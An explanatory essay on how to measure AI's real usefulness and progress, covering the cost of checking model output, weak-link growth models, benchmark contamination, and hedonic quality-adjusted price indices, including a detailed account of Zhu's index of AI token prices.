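Delegating takes less than 60 minutes on average only if p is above 25%. A model that improves from 5% to 20% quadruples its score, but the accountant would still be faster writing the report herself. At 50%, delegating takes 45 minutes on average. Even with a perfect model it takes 15, so she can be at most four times as fast if she keeps checking everything at the same speed.

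Suppose she catches only 80% of the failures, and each one she misses takes ten hours of repairs and apologies. A failure then adds 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600 = 168 minutes on average instead of 60, and the success rate above which delegation saves time rises from 25% to 73%. (Her own reports may also contain mistakes, which would lower that figure.) The success rate a user needs therefore depends heavily on how much damage a missed error does, which is why the same model can be useful for drafting emails but not for filing tax returns.

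*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) uses nearly the same formula for its professional tasks. An expert reviews the model's draft and redoes the task if the draft is worse than what the expert would have produced. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, discusses the results for GPT-5, where the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as without the model when it gets one try per task. The "100×" figure in the GDPval announcement included only the model's working time.

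The speed-up of 1.12 applies if the expert throws away every inferior draft. If those drafts took no time to fix, the speed-up would be 3.56, and *Counting the Bandages* takes the true figure to be somewhere between the two. Better drafts could not raise the speed-up much above 3.56, because review alone takes 27% of the time the expert would need for the task. Below that limit, a better model still helps a great deal. GPT-5's speed-up of 1.12 implies that it beat the expert about 39% of the time. By the same formula, a model that won 80% of the time would make the expert about 2.1 times as fast.

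### Weak links

Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster again raises this only to 4.8, and an infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 5.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. In their model, output depends on many tasks that can't easily stand in for one another:

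Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Here σ is set at 0.3. When σ is below 1, any task can be a "weak link", because total output can't exceed that of the task with the lowest output.

Suppose ten tasks each produce one unit. If machines raise the output of eight tasks to ten units each while the other two stay the same, total output rises to 1.98 times its old level. If those eight produced an infinite amount, it would rise to only 1.99 times, so improvement beyond the first tenfold gain adds almost nothing to total output. Total output would rise further if workers moved from the automated tasks to the two that still need them.

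As evidence for a low σ, Jones and Tonetti point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Computing became so abundant that an extra unit of it was worth very little. They also estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less by 2023. If AI follows the same pattern, higher scores on tasks it already does well will add little, and most of the benefit will come when it can take over tasks that people still do.

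The model's forecasts vary widely. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, but if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The figures are preliminary, and the estimates of when firms automated which tasks came from asking ChatGPT, a step the paper calls "heroic".

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks beliefs about weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. The dispute is more about timing than arithmetic. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth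 explodes once machines have taken over the last human tasks, but the historical data can't show how soon AI will do that.

Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that slow down useful work may speed up harm, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. They could, for example, use AI to hack the financial system.

### Firms that have to reorganise first

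A firm may be able to change a weak link, such as an approval process designed for a time when drafts were scarce, but doing so takes time and money. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) models this as organisational capital, which covers redesigned processes and firm-specific skills. A manufacturer that buys flexible machinery, for example, also has to reassign jobs, renegotiate with suppliers and change how it rewards staff. In the model, firms have to build up this capital before they can get the full benefit of AI, so its usefulness lags behind what the technology can do.

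The lag can be long even when the change is worthwhile. If a team spends 400 hours redesigning its work to save 10 hours a week, it needs 40 weeks to break even. Until then, the firm's records would show a net loss of time, even as several new models came out with higher scores.

An example in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), by Rui Yang Teo, shows how much a model's surroundings matter. One regional division of a large company processes 97% of its supplier invoices without human help, while another processes only 67%. The obstacles include suppliers with several bank accounts and inconsistent tax treatment. The company could close some of this gap by standardising its suppliers' records, but a model with better judgment might also be able to handle the records as they are.

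Teo and a co-author then built a system of AI agents to resolve invoice errors. The most capable and expensive set-up resolved 91% of the test invoices, while a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Teo concludes that fit with the task matters more than raw capability. That is plausible, but the test included only 44 invoices, and the difference of four between the set-ups could be chance.

### Inflated scores

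Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do. The best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test material in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test, but 20% of the questions have leaked and it has memorised all their answers. It will score 68%. If 40% have leaked by the time its successor comes out, the successor will score 76% without being any better at the subject.

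*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looks for contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Rewording the questions reduced the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. In another experiment, 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models relied partly on familiar wording, but it may overstate contamination, because rewording can also make a question less clear or change its meaning, especially in law.

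According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Models that can use the internet may also find a solution during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a run on that benchmark scores zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution. Such contamination also affects comparisons of models or prices over time when researchers use the contaminated test as an anchor benchmark.

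A developer can inflate a score without leaked answers by training the model intensively on tasks of the same type. The model gains a real but narrow skill, which is harder to detect than memorisation. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results that illustrate the difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and GPT-6 Astra 89.9%. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Astra 57.9%. Cognition does not explain this reversal. Narrow training on the older test would produce it, but so would an older test that had become too easy to show the difference between the two models.

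### When usefulness jumps and scores do not

Several of these mechanisms can also make usefulness grow much faster than scores. Suppose the accountant's report has 20 steps that must all be right, and that errors are independent. She still needs 60 minutes to write it herself and 15 to check the model's version, and she catches every failure.

| Success per step | Success on the whole report | Minutes saved by delegating |
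|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | none |
| 93% | 23% | none |
| 95% | 36% | 7 |
| 97% | 54% | 18 |
| 99% | 82% | 34 |

The gain from 90% to 93% saves her no time, while the smaller gain from 97% to 99% saves her 16 more minutes on every report. Someone who watched only the step score would see steady progress and might even call it slow near the top. If many users have similar tasks, AI will become useful to them at about the same time, and they will feel that it has suddenly started to work.

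Removing the last weak links has a similar effect. If AI speeds up 80% of a job tenfold, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Extending the same speedup to the remaining 20% makes the job 10 times as fast, a larger gain in speed than the first 80% produced.

Usefulness can also jump because the product around the model improves. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that AI coding ability changed dramatically between April and December 2025, and that much of the change came from harnesses rather than better models. A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and keep track of a long task. Many users saw the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code in November 2025 as a turning point, yet Opus 4.5 scored no higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities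 Index.

This doesn't prove that the harness caused the improvement. The model's longer time horizon on METR's tasks suggests that the model itself may have improved too. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham describes coding agents "starting to just work" as a jump in ability that made some hard benchmark tasks solvable. He suspects that AI companies had been training their models on many more kinds of task than the public benchmarks contain. The post is also mainly an account of what software engineers noticed, and users can misjudge how much an AI system helps them.

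### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could separate the model's effect from the product's by running an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness. If the new harness helps both models about equally and switching models makes little difference, the product accounts for the improvement. If neither change helps much alone but the two together do, the new model may have become reliable enough to use the new harness, and a benchmark that varied only one of them would not show this.

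One way to investigate the rejected pull requests is to give the model the same task twice, once as the user wrote it and once with the maintainer's unwritten preferences spelled out. If the merge rate jumps, the model lacked information rather than skill. A second experiment could let the model revise its patch after a review, as a human contributor would. METR expects such changes to help but didn't test them. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the gap METR found, because a memorised copy of the accepted patch would satisfy the maintainers as well as pass the tests.

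Contamination shows up most clearly when a model scores lower on new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Evaluators have to check the difficulty on people, or on models trained before the old test came out, since otherwise a lower score may just mean that the new questions are harder. Unreliability shows up when a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and fails the same question on others.

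A firm would have to record the time it spends on drafting, checking, redoing and waiting separately to tell whether the problem is checking or a weak link. If it's checking, drafting time falls and review time rises. With a weak link, finished drafts wait at a stage that AI hasn't changed, such as a client's signature or a laboratory test. The remedies differ too, because a more trustworthy model would reduce the time spent checking but not the wait for a signature.

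The best way to test whether firms need to reorganise is to keep the model fixed. If a firm saves more time with the same model in its second year than in its first, the improvement came from the firm. Few firms will collect this data unless they plan to, because most switch to new models and then can't tell how much of the gain they would have made with the old one.

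## How economists separate a price change from a quality change

Few firms record how much time a model saves them, but the prices of AI models are public. A price series could measure progress if someone could work out how much of each price change reflects a change in quality. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, mostly for cars and computers.

Suppose a new computer is twice as fast as last year's model and costs the same $1,000. Its sticker price hasn't changed, but the price per unit of speed has halved. A third measure compares the new computer's price with what shops charged last year for an equally fast machine. If that machine cost $1,300, the price of that quality has fallen by 23%. Economists usually prefer this approach because it doesn't assume that twice the speed is worth twice the money.

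Average prices can mislead even more. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* (Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average price of notebook computers has been rising because of a shift towards higher-quality models.

### Matched-model and hedonic indices

A matched-model index averages the price changes of only those products on sale in both periods. Because each product is compared with itself, quality can't distort the result. But this comparison isn't possible for products that are introduced or withdrawn between the periods. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics handles replacements. If analysts judge a replacement comparable to the old product, they count the whole price difference as inflation. If they don't, they usually leave the difference out, which amounts to assuming that it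 all reflects quality. They use hedonic methods for only about 7.5% of goods.

Leaving out products that disappear biases the index. Pakes (2003) points out in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* that a product often disappears because something better has made it worth less. If the shop had kept selling it, its price would probably have fallen. A matched-model index therefore tends to omit the products that lost the most value.

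A hedonic index uses a regression of price on quality to compare different products at constant quality. The simplest version is the time-dummy regression:

log p = α + βq + δ_t

Here p is a product's price in month t, and q is its quality on some numerical scale. α is the log price of a product of quality zero in month 1, and β is how much the log price rises with each extra unit of quality. δ_t is the month effect, which is the log price in month t minus the log price in month 1 for products of the same quality. It is zero in month 1 by definition. If δ_t is negative, the same quality has become cheaper since month 1.

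### A worked example

In month 1, a shop sells models A and B. In month 2, it adds C and D.

| Model | Quality | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $4 | $4, if still on sale |
| B | 1 | $8 | $8, if still on sale |
| C | 1 | – | $4 |
| D | 2 | – | $8 |

The matched-model index compares each product's price with its own earlier price. If A and B stay on sale at unchanged prices, the index shows no change, even though C offers the same quality as B at half the price.

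For the hedonic index it's convenient to use logarithms to base 2, so that $4 becomes 2, $8 becomes 3, and a fall of 1 means that the price has halved. The regression gives

δ₂ = (change in average log price) − β × (change in average quality)

The average log price is 2.5 in both months, so the first term is zero. Average quality rises from 0.5 to 1. β depends on how far each model's quality and log price are from that month's averages. The products of these two differences add up to 0.5 in month 1 and 1 in month 2, and the squared quality differences add up to 0.5 and 2. Dividing the total of the products by the total of the squares gives β = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so δ₂ = −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. Since 2^(−0.3) is about 0.81, the index falls by about 19%.

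If A and B leave the market, no model is on sale in both months, so there is no matched-model index. The hedonic index now compares A and B with C and D. In each month, one more unit of quality doubles the price, so β = 1. Average quality rises from 0.5 to 1.5. δ₂ is −1, so the index falls by 50%.

The new models and their prices are the same in both cases, but the results differ because the regression gives an obsolete listing as much weight as a current one. An informed buyer would have no reason to pay $8 for B when C costs $4. If the regression weighted models by sales, and nobody bought A or B any more, the fall would be 50% even with both still listed.

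Deleting old listings can also make prices appear to fall. Suppose the shop keeps A and B through month 2 and removes them in month 3, while C and D stay listed at the same prices. A regression on months 2 and 3 shows another fall of 19%, although nothing has become cheaper.

But an old listing isn't always obsolete. A customer who has built a system around B may keep paying $8 because switching is expensive, and for that customer the price hasn't fallen. A price list alone can't show how many such customers there are.

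If the shop cuts the price of A to $2 and B to $4 when the new models arrive, both kinds of index fall by 50%. So a matched-model index can work well in a fast-moving market as long as sellers reprice their old products.

### Cars, computers and microprocessors

Andrew Court introduced hedonic price indices in 1939, using cars as his example, and Zvi Griliches revived them in 1961. They argued that when a new model has more desirable features than the old one, statisticians shouldn't count the whole price difference as inflation.

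Computers made the problem much larger. In Pakes's data for 1995 to 1999, about 85% of the personal computers on sale in one year were no longer sold the next. His hedonic indices fell by 15% to 19% a year, while the matched-model indices barely changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began using a similar adjustment for computers in the consumer price index in 1998.

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) is the closest precedent for AI because it uses benchmark scores to measure the quality of Intel's desktop processors. The scores came from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times processors on standard tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. The official producer price index suggested that processor prices had almost stopped falling, even though the chips kept improving.

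The cause was a change in Intel's price lists. Intel cut the posted price of every chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year. For chips introduced from 2010 to 2012, it did so for only about 20%. New chips still offered more performance for the money, but an index that followed each chip's own price could no longer detect this. Byrne and colleagues compared several indices, with these average changes per year:

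| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, first-year prices only | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all posted prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices only | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Obsolete listings in real data cause the gap between the first two rows in the last period. Intel may have given large customers unlisted discounts on older chips, or it may have charged the posted prices and sold few of those chips. Byrne and colleagues couldn't tell which, but either way the old listings would make the price decline look too slow, so they prefer the index that uses only each chip's first four quarterly prices.

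A simpler check also casts doubt on the official figure. The average posted price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a slowdown near the end. Since newer chips were also better, the price of a given level of quality must have fallen faster.

The quality measure in the third row misses the improvement in chips. Chips had gained much of their performance from higher clock speeds, until heat became a problem around 2004. Intel then put several processing cores on each chip and improved their design. The regressions on technical features included the number of cores but still implied that quality had almost stopped improving. Yet they explained about 70% of the variation in prices, compared with 45% for the regressions using SPEC scores. A regression can explain well why some chips cost more than others in a given year and still miss how much chips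 improve from one year to the next.

Hedonic indices don't always show the larger fall. Between 2000 and 2004, the official index for processors fell faster than the hedonic ones. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, used neural networks to turn the text and photos of clothes on Amazon into about 2,000 numerical features. Their hedonic index fell by 1.0% a year from 2013 to 2017, while the matched-model index fell by 3.1%. They suggest that the matched-model index accumulated small errors through frequent compounding. End-of-season sales could also exaggerate its fall. If a shop marks a shirt down until it sells out and then replaces it with a similar one at full price, a matched-model index records every markdown but not the return to full price.

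### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour, so they are closer to AI companies, which sell a service by the token. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, reviews attempts to adjust cloud prices for quality. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built hedonic indices for Amazon's computing and database services, but used a matched-model index for storage. Coyle and Nguyen lacked the data for a regression, so they divided Amazon's prices by Amazon's own unit of computing performance. Sawyer and O'Bryan, at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, tried time-dummy regressions, measuring quality by either the provider's own benchmark or the features of the underlying processors. They presented this as an exploration rather than an official index.

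Dividing price by performance is simple, but it assumes that a product's price rises in proportion to its performance. According to the regressions by Byrne and colleagues, however, a desktop processor that was 10% faster cost about 28% more in most years from 2007 to 2012.

### What a hedonic index means

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, provided the standard theory. Buyers differ in how much they would pay for quality, sellers differ in what it costs them to provide it, and competition produces a schedule of prices that matches buyers with sellers. In month 1 of the example, B costs $4 more than A, so the extra quality is worth at least $4 to buyers who choose B and at most $4 to those who choose A. The slope of the price schedule therefore doesn't show what quality is worth to every buyer.

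Prices also include profit margins, which depend on competition. When a faster computer arrives, the margin on the previous leader shrinks, so the regression coefficients can change even if costs and tastes haven't. Pakes found that the coefficients changed erratically from year to year and sometimes had the wrong sign, while the price index hardly depended on which features he included. He concludes that the index can be useful even if the coefficients have no economic interpretation.

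This also limits what an index can show about technology. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel urge researchers to be cautious in linking semiconductor prices to the pace of technical progress, even over moderately long periods.

Pakes's main theoretical result is that the hedonic index gives an upper bound on the change in the cost of living, meaning the income people need to stay as well off as before. In the version of the example where A and B leave the market, someone who paid $8 for B can get the same quality in month 2 by buying C for $4. This buyer could lose $4 of income and be no worse off, and might do better still by buying D. If the index falls by 50%, the true cost has therefore fallen by at least 50% for this buyer.

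The argument holds only if the old quality, or something close to it, is still available, and for someone who bought A it isn't. The regression estimates a month 2 price of $2 for quality 0, but no such product exists. This buyer has to spend $4 on C, and if C's extra quality is worth only 50 cents to them, they gain 50 cents rather than $2.

One of Pakes's remedies is to give a missing product the price of the cheapest available one that is at least as good. The month 1 purchases, one A and one B, cost $12. In month 2, two units of C cost $8, so the index falls by a third instead of a half. In his computer data, dropping models outside the range still on sale made little difference. The proof applies to an index that revalues last period's products at this period's prices, so the bound doesn't automatically hold for a time-dummy index.

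Even a valid bound can be far from the truth. Suppose a new service costs $20 a month and attracts 1,000 subscribers, and that demand would fall in a straight line to zero at $50. The subscribers' total gain is then half of $30 × 1,000, or $15,000 a month. A matched-model index omits this gain because the service had no price before its launch, and a hedonic index omits it too. The economist Jerry Hausman proposed using the price at which nobody would buy the service, here $50, as its price before launch. The launch then counts as a price cut from $50 to $20. The $50 figure is hard to estimate because it usually lies well outside the range of observed prices.

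A hedonic index can also overstate the benefit to users. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* argues that this may have happened with computers, if the aim is to measure how much new machines help people with their current software. Buyers may pay for speed they won't need until more demanding programs come out. Similarly, a firm might pay for a more capable AI model before it has work that requires one.

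### Inferring quality from demand

Demand-based indices avoid measuring quality directly. If a new product quickly takes a large share of spending, buyers presumably think it offers good value. A method developed by Robert Feenstra turns this into an adjustment to the log of a matched-model index:

adjustment = ln(λ_t / λ_(t−1)) / (σ − 1)

λ_t is the share of this period's spending that goes to products sold in both periods, and λ_(t−1) is the share of last period's spending that went to those same products. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between products that buyers choose from rather than tasks in production.

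Suppose no products leave the market and new ones take 20% of spending, so λ_(t−1) is 1 and λ_t is 0.8. If σ is 6, the adjustment is ln(0.8)/5, which lowers the index by 4.4%. If σ is 3, it lowers the index by 10.6%, so a modest error in σ can change the result a lot. The adjustment is larger when σ is low because products are then poor substitutes, and the new ones must offer something buyers couldn't get before.

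Ehrlich and colleagues compared demand-based and hedonic methods using shop sales of electronics, clothing and food. Their preferred hedonic index, which averages each product's spending share over the two periods, showed annual inflation 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower than a traditional index with fixed weights. The CUPI, a demand-based index that also allows tastes to change, showed inflation 3.2 to 12.4 points lower than the traditional index.

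The CUPI was much more sensitive to technical choices. For boys' jeans, it fell by nearly 35% a year, more than 25 percentage points faster than any other index in the comparison. Clearance discounts may be the reason. When only a few pairs of an old style are left, their price and sales are both low, and the formula treats the low sales as a sign that people dislike them.

The hedonic method in the same study also partly accounts for quality that the data don't describe. If a memory card costs more than its listed features would predict, it probably has some other advantage, so Ehrlich and colleagues use the unexplained part of last period's price to help predict the next price change. When they left out memory size, an obviously important feature, the index hardly changed. This suggests that an index can still be reliable with an incomplete list of features, at least when old and new products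 overlap in the market.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies release better models at prices close to those of the models they replace, and they rarely change the prices of old ones. A matched-model index therefore misses most of the improvement, as it did with Intel's chips. Zhu finds that quality-adjusted AI prices have fallen several times as fast as such an index shows. Obsolete listings are also a problem, because public price lists don't show how much of each model customers buy. Using only each model's early prices would help, as would weighting models by use.

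Quality is harder to measure. A SPEC score is based on the time a processor takes to finish fixed tasks, so "twice as fast" has a clear meaning. AI models have no agreed physical measure of this kind. Benchmark-based capability scales can rank models, but a hedonic index also depends on how far apart the models are on the scale. Suppose that A and B leave the market in the worked example, and that the scale puts C at 1.1, slightly above B, and D at 2.1. The index then falls by 53%. If a different scale puts C at 1.9 and D at 2.9, the index falls by 73%, even though both scales rank the four models in the same order.

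Byrne and colleagues avoided one version of this problem because each of their regressions covered only two years. When SPEC replaced its tests in 2006, they switched to the new scores and never had to place a chip from 2000 and one from 2013 on the same scale. An AI index could do the same if enough models on sale at about the same time had been tested on the same benchmarks.

The unit of sale is also less stable for models than for chips. Models are sold by the token, and different models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

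Prices may also be well below cost. Suppose a company charges $5 for a service that costs $10 to provide, and a year later it has cut the cost to $5 but kept the price the same. A price index shows no progress, although the cost has halved. If another company's costs stay the same but it raises its price to cover them, the index rises although the technology is no worse. Pakes notes that sellers of new goods can have good reasons to charge less than cost at first, for example because production gets cheaper with experience or because early customers tell others about the product. In such cases the index still measures what buyers pay, but it is a poor guide to technical progress.

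Finally, many people use AI without paying. The regression uses the logarithm of price, which is undefined at zero, so it can't include free use. If a company puts a better model into its free chatbot, users benefit but the price stays at zero. Demand-based indices also miss this gain, because they infer quality from spending and free users spend nothing.

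## Quality-adjusted price indices for AI services

From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price of AI models sold by the token fell by about 40% a year, while a matched-model index for the same market fell by about 7% a year. These are Zhu's main estimates in the November 2026 version of the paper. Zhu reports them as log rates (yearly declines in the natural logarithm of price) of 0.51 and 0.07. The 95% interval for the first rate, 0.11 to 0.89, is equivalent to a fall of 10% to 59% a year.

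The choice of price index greatly affects measured output, because statisticians divide spending by the index to find out how much more people bought. If spending on AI services grows by 50% in a year, an index that falls by 7% implies that the quantity bought grew by 61%, while an index that falls by 40% implies that it grew by 150%.

### From price lists to a capability scale

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, with input weighted three to one. GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, would have a blended price of $20 per million. The data cover models that produce text and code, and exclude subscriptions, discounts, and image or video generation.

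The quality measure comes from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, which cover 782 models. The formula is close to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error, where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. Zhu fixes the scale by giving the science benchmark GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

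Ten anchor benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones. To qualify, a benchmark needs at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later ones, and the later scores must still vary enough to tell the models apart. Zhu estimates the anchors' difficulties and slopes first, then holds them fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents a new benchmark with only a few scores from distorting the link between old and new models, but any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

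Zhu then runs the time-dummy regression of price on capability and month over a 13-month window that moves forward one month at a time. The index chains together 18 monthly price changes, each estimated from the last two months of a window. The rolling window allows the price of capability to vary over time. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

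### A few new models account for most of the fall

The whole decline in the quality-adjusted price comes from better models, since the average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. At the prices buyers faced for extra capability, this was equivalent to a price cut of 0.58 a year, and 0.07 − 0.58 gives the fall of 0.51.

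Half of the index's fall came in two months. It fell by 0.15 in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and by 0.23 in September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were added. The next-largest fall, of 0.10 in May 2025, came mainly from GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Most of these models are small, cheap versions of larger ones. In all three months, the prices of models already on sale hardly changed.

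The index rose by 0.05 in the first seven months of 2026, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Quality-adjusted prices may still have been falling, since the lower end of the interval would amount to a fall of about 28% a year. The window also ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra. But extrapolating the 40% rate means relying on a few months of 2025. Starting the calculation just one month later, in February 2025, leaves out the first step and lowers the log rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

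The first version of the paper reported a rate of 0.73 because it included August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from current web pages instead of archived ones, and almost all the listings changed. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. The apparent fall in August therefore came mostly from the change of source. Zhu cut the month after seeing the result, against a rule set in advance, but the evidence for cutting it is strong.

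The index also gives every model the same weight because spending data were lacking. GPT-5 nano alone therefore accounts for 43% of September's fall, regardless of how many people switched to it. For 56 models, Zhu had 2025 data on token use from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Weighting these models by use increased the annual fall in prices from 86% to 95% (from 1.94 to 3.07 in logs). This suggests that the unweighted index could understate the fall. But even without weights, prices in this subset fell far faster than in the main index, so the result may not apply to the rest of the market.

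### Three ways to handle uncertain scores

Capability estimates are uncertain for models with only a few test results, and the size of the estimated price fall depends on how the regression handles this uncertainty. The simplest approach treats each capability estimate as exact and gives a rate of 0.89.

Zhu's main method, chosen before the analysis, draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability from the range consistent with its scores, calculates the index with each set of draws, and combines the results. The method draws these values without using prices, so they add random variation that weakens the estimated relationship between price and capability. This lowers the estimated price of extra capability to about 61% of its value under the simple approach, which is why 0.51 is the lowest of the three estimates that use all ten anchors.

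The third method, regression calibration, moves each uncertain estimate towards the average of the models that entered in the same month:

adjusted capability = μ + λ(estimate − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

μ is that month's average, τ² is the variance of true capability around it and s is the model's standard error. Suppose μ is 1 and a model's estimated capability is 2. With τ² at Zhu's value of 0.275, a typical standard error of 0.135 gives an adjusted capability of 1.94. If the standard error is 0.5, the adjusted value is 1.52. This method puts the rate at 0.75. The data can't show which method is right, and Zhu doesn't claim to know.

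### Testing the anchors

Before estimating anything, Zhu registered an audit of the capability scale. Its first step is to check whether the benchmark scores reflect capability, since contamination, for example, would inflate some models' scores. The best test is to compare models released before and after the benchmark. But seven of the ten anchor benchmarks are older than nearly all the models in the data, so they have too few earlier models for this comparison.

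Zhu's fallback was to group models by year of release. If two models have the same overall capability, they should do about equally well on any one benchmark, regardless of when they came out. The test checks this, allowing for the way scores bunch up near 100%. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI.

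Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years, such as possible changes in what developers train them to do. Another concern is that developers reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of those on the other benchmarks.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of the 496 models that have prices and appear on both scales hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price index changed a lot:

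| Treatment of uncertainty | Log rate with all ten anchors | Log rate without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Removing the anchors lowers the rate by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 when the estimates are treated as exact. With plausible values, the reduction is only 0.17 and could be zero. All six central estimates are well above the matched-model rate of 0.07, but two of the three intervals in the last column are consistent with no fall.

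These results show that the size of the price fall depends heavily on benchmarks whose soundness nobody can now check properly. They don't prove that the six anchors are contaminated, because the same audit that flagged them also determined which ones to remove. The anchors that passed the audit could still be contaminated.

### How spacing changes the index when the ranking stays the same

In the earlier example with two scales, the index changed because the scales disagreed about how much better the new models were. It can also change when they agree about that. Suppose a company sells models P and Q in the first month and replaces them with R and S in the second. P and R cost $1, and Q and S cost $4. Two capability scales rank the four models in the same order but space them differently:

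| Model | Month | Price | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | $4 | 2 | 4 |
| S | 2 | $4 | 3 | 5 |

On scale 1, R is halfway between P and Q. In the first month, two more units of capability quadrupled the price, so one unit doubled it and a model like R would have cost $2. R now costs $1, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 50%. On scale 2, R is only a quarter of the way from P to Q. A model like R would have cost about $1.41 in the first month, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%. The same calculations for S produce the same two percentages.

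On both scales, the new models are one unit better than the old ones, but buyers pay less for a unit on scale 2 because the same $3 price difference is spread over four units instead of two. Multiplying every capability by ten would not change the index, since the price of a unit would fall to a tenth, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does change it.

Something similar happened in Zhu's data. Removing contaminated tests, which might be expected to exaggerate how much better the new models are, hardly changed the average gain in capability. It went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations when the estimates are treated as exact. But the price of a unit of capability fell by about half. A rank correlation can't detect this, so a statistical agency that adopted such an index would also have to test the spacing of the index's scale.

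### The price of a completed task

Because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, Zhu also built indices in which each model's price is its posted price multiplied by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of test tasks.

The results are inconclusive. One index rises by 0.31 log points a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The indices cover different months, but the main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. If an update in early 2026 made a model use fewer tokens, an index would not reflect the saving.

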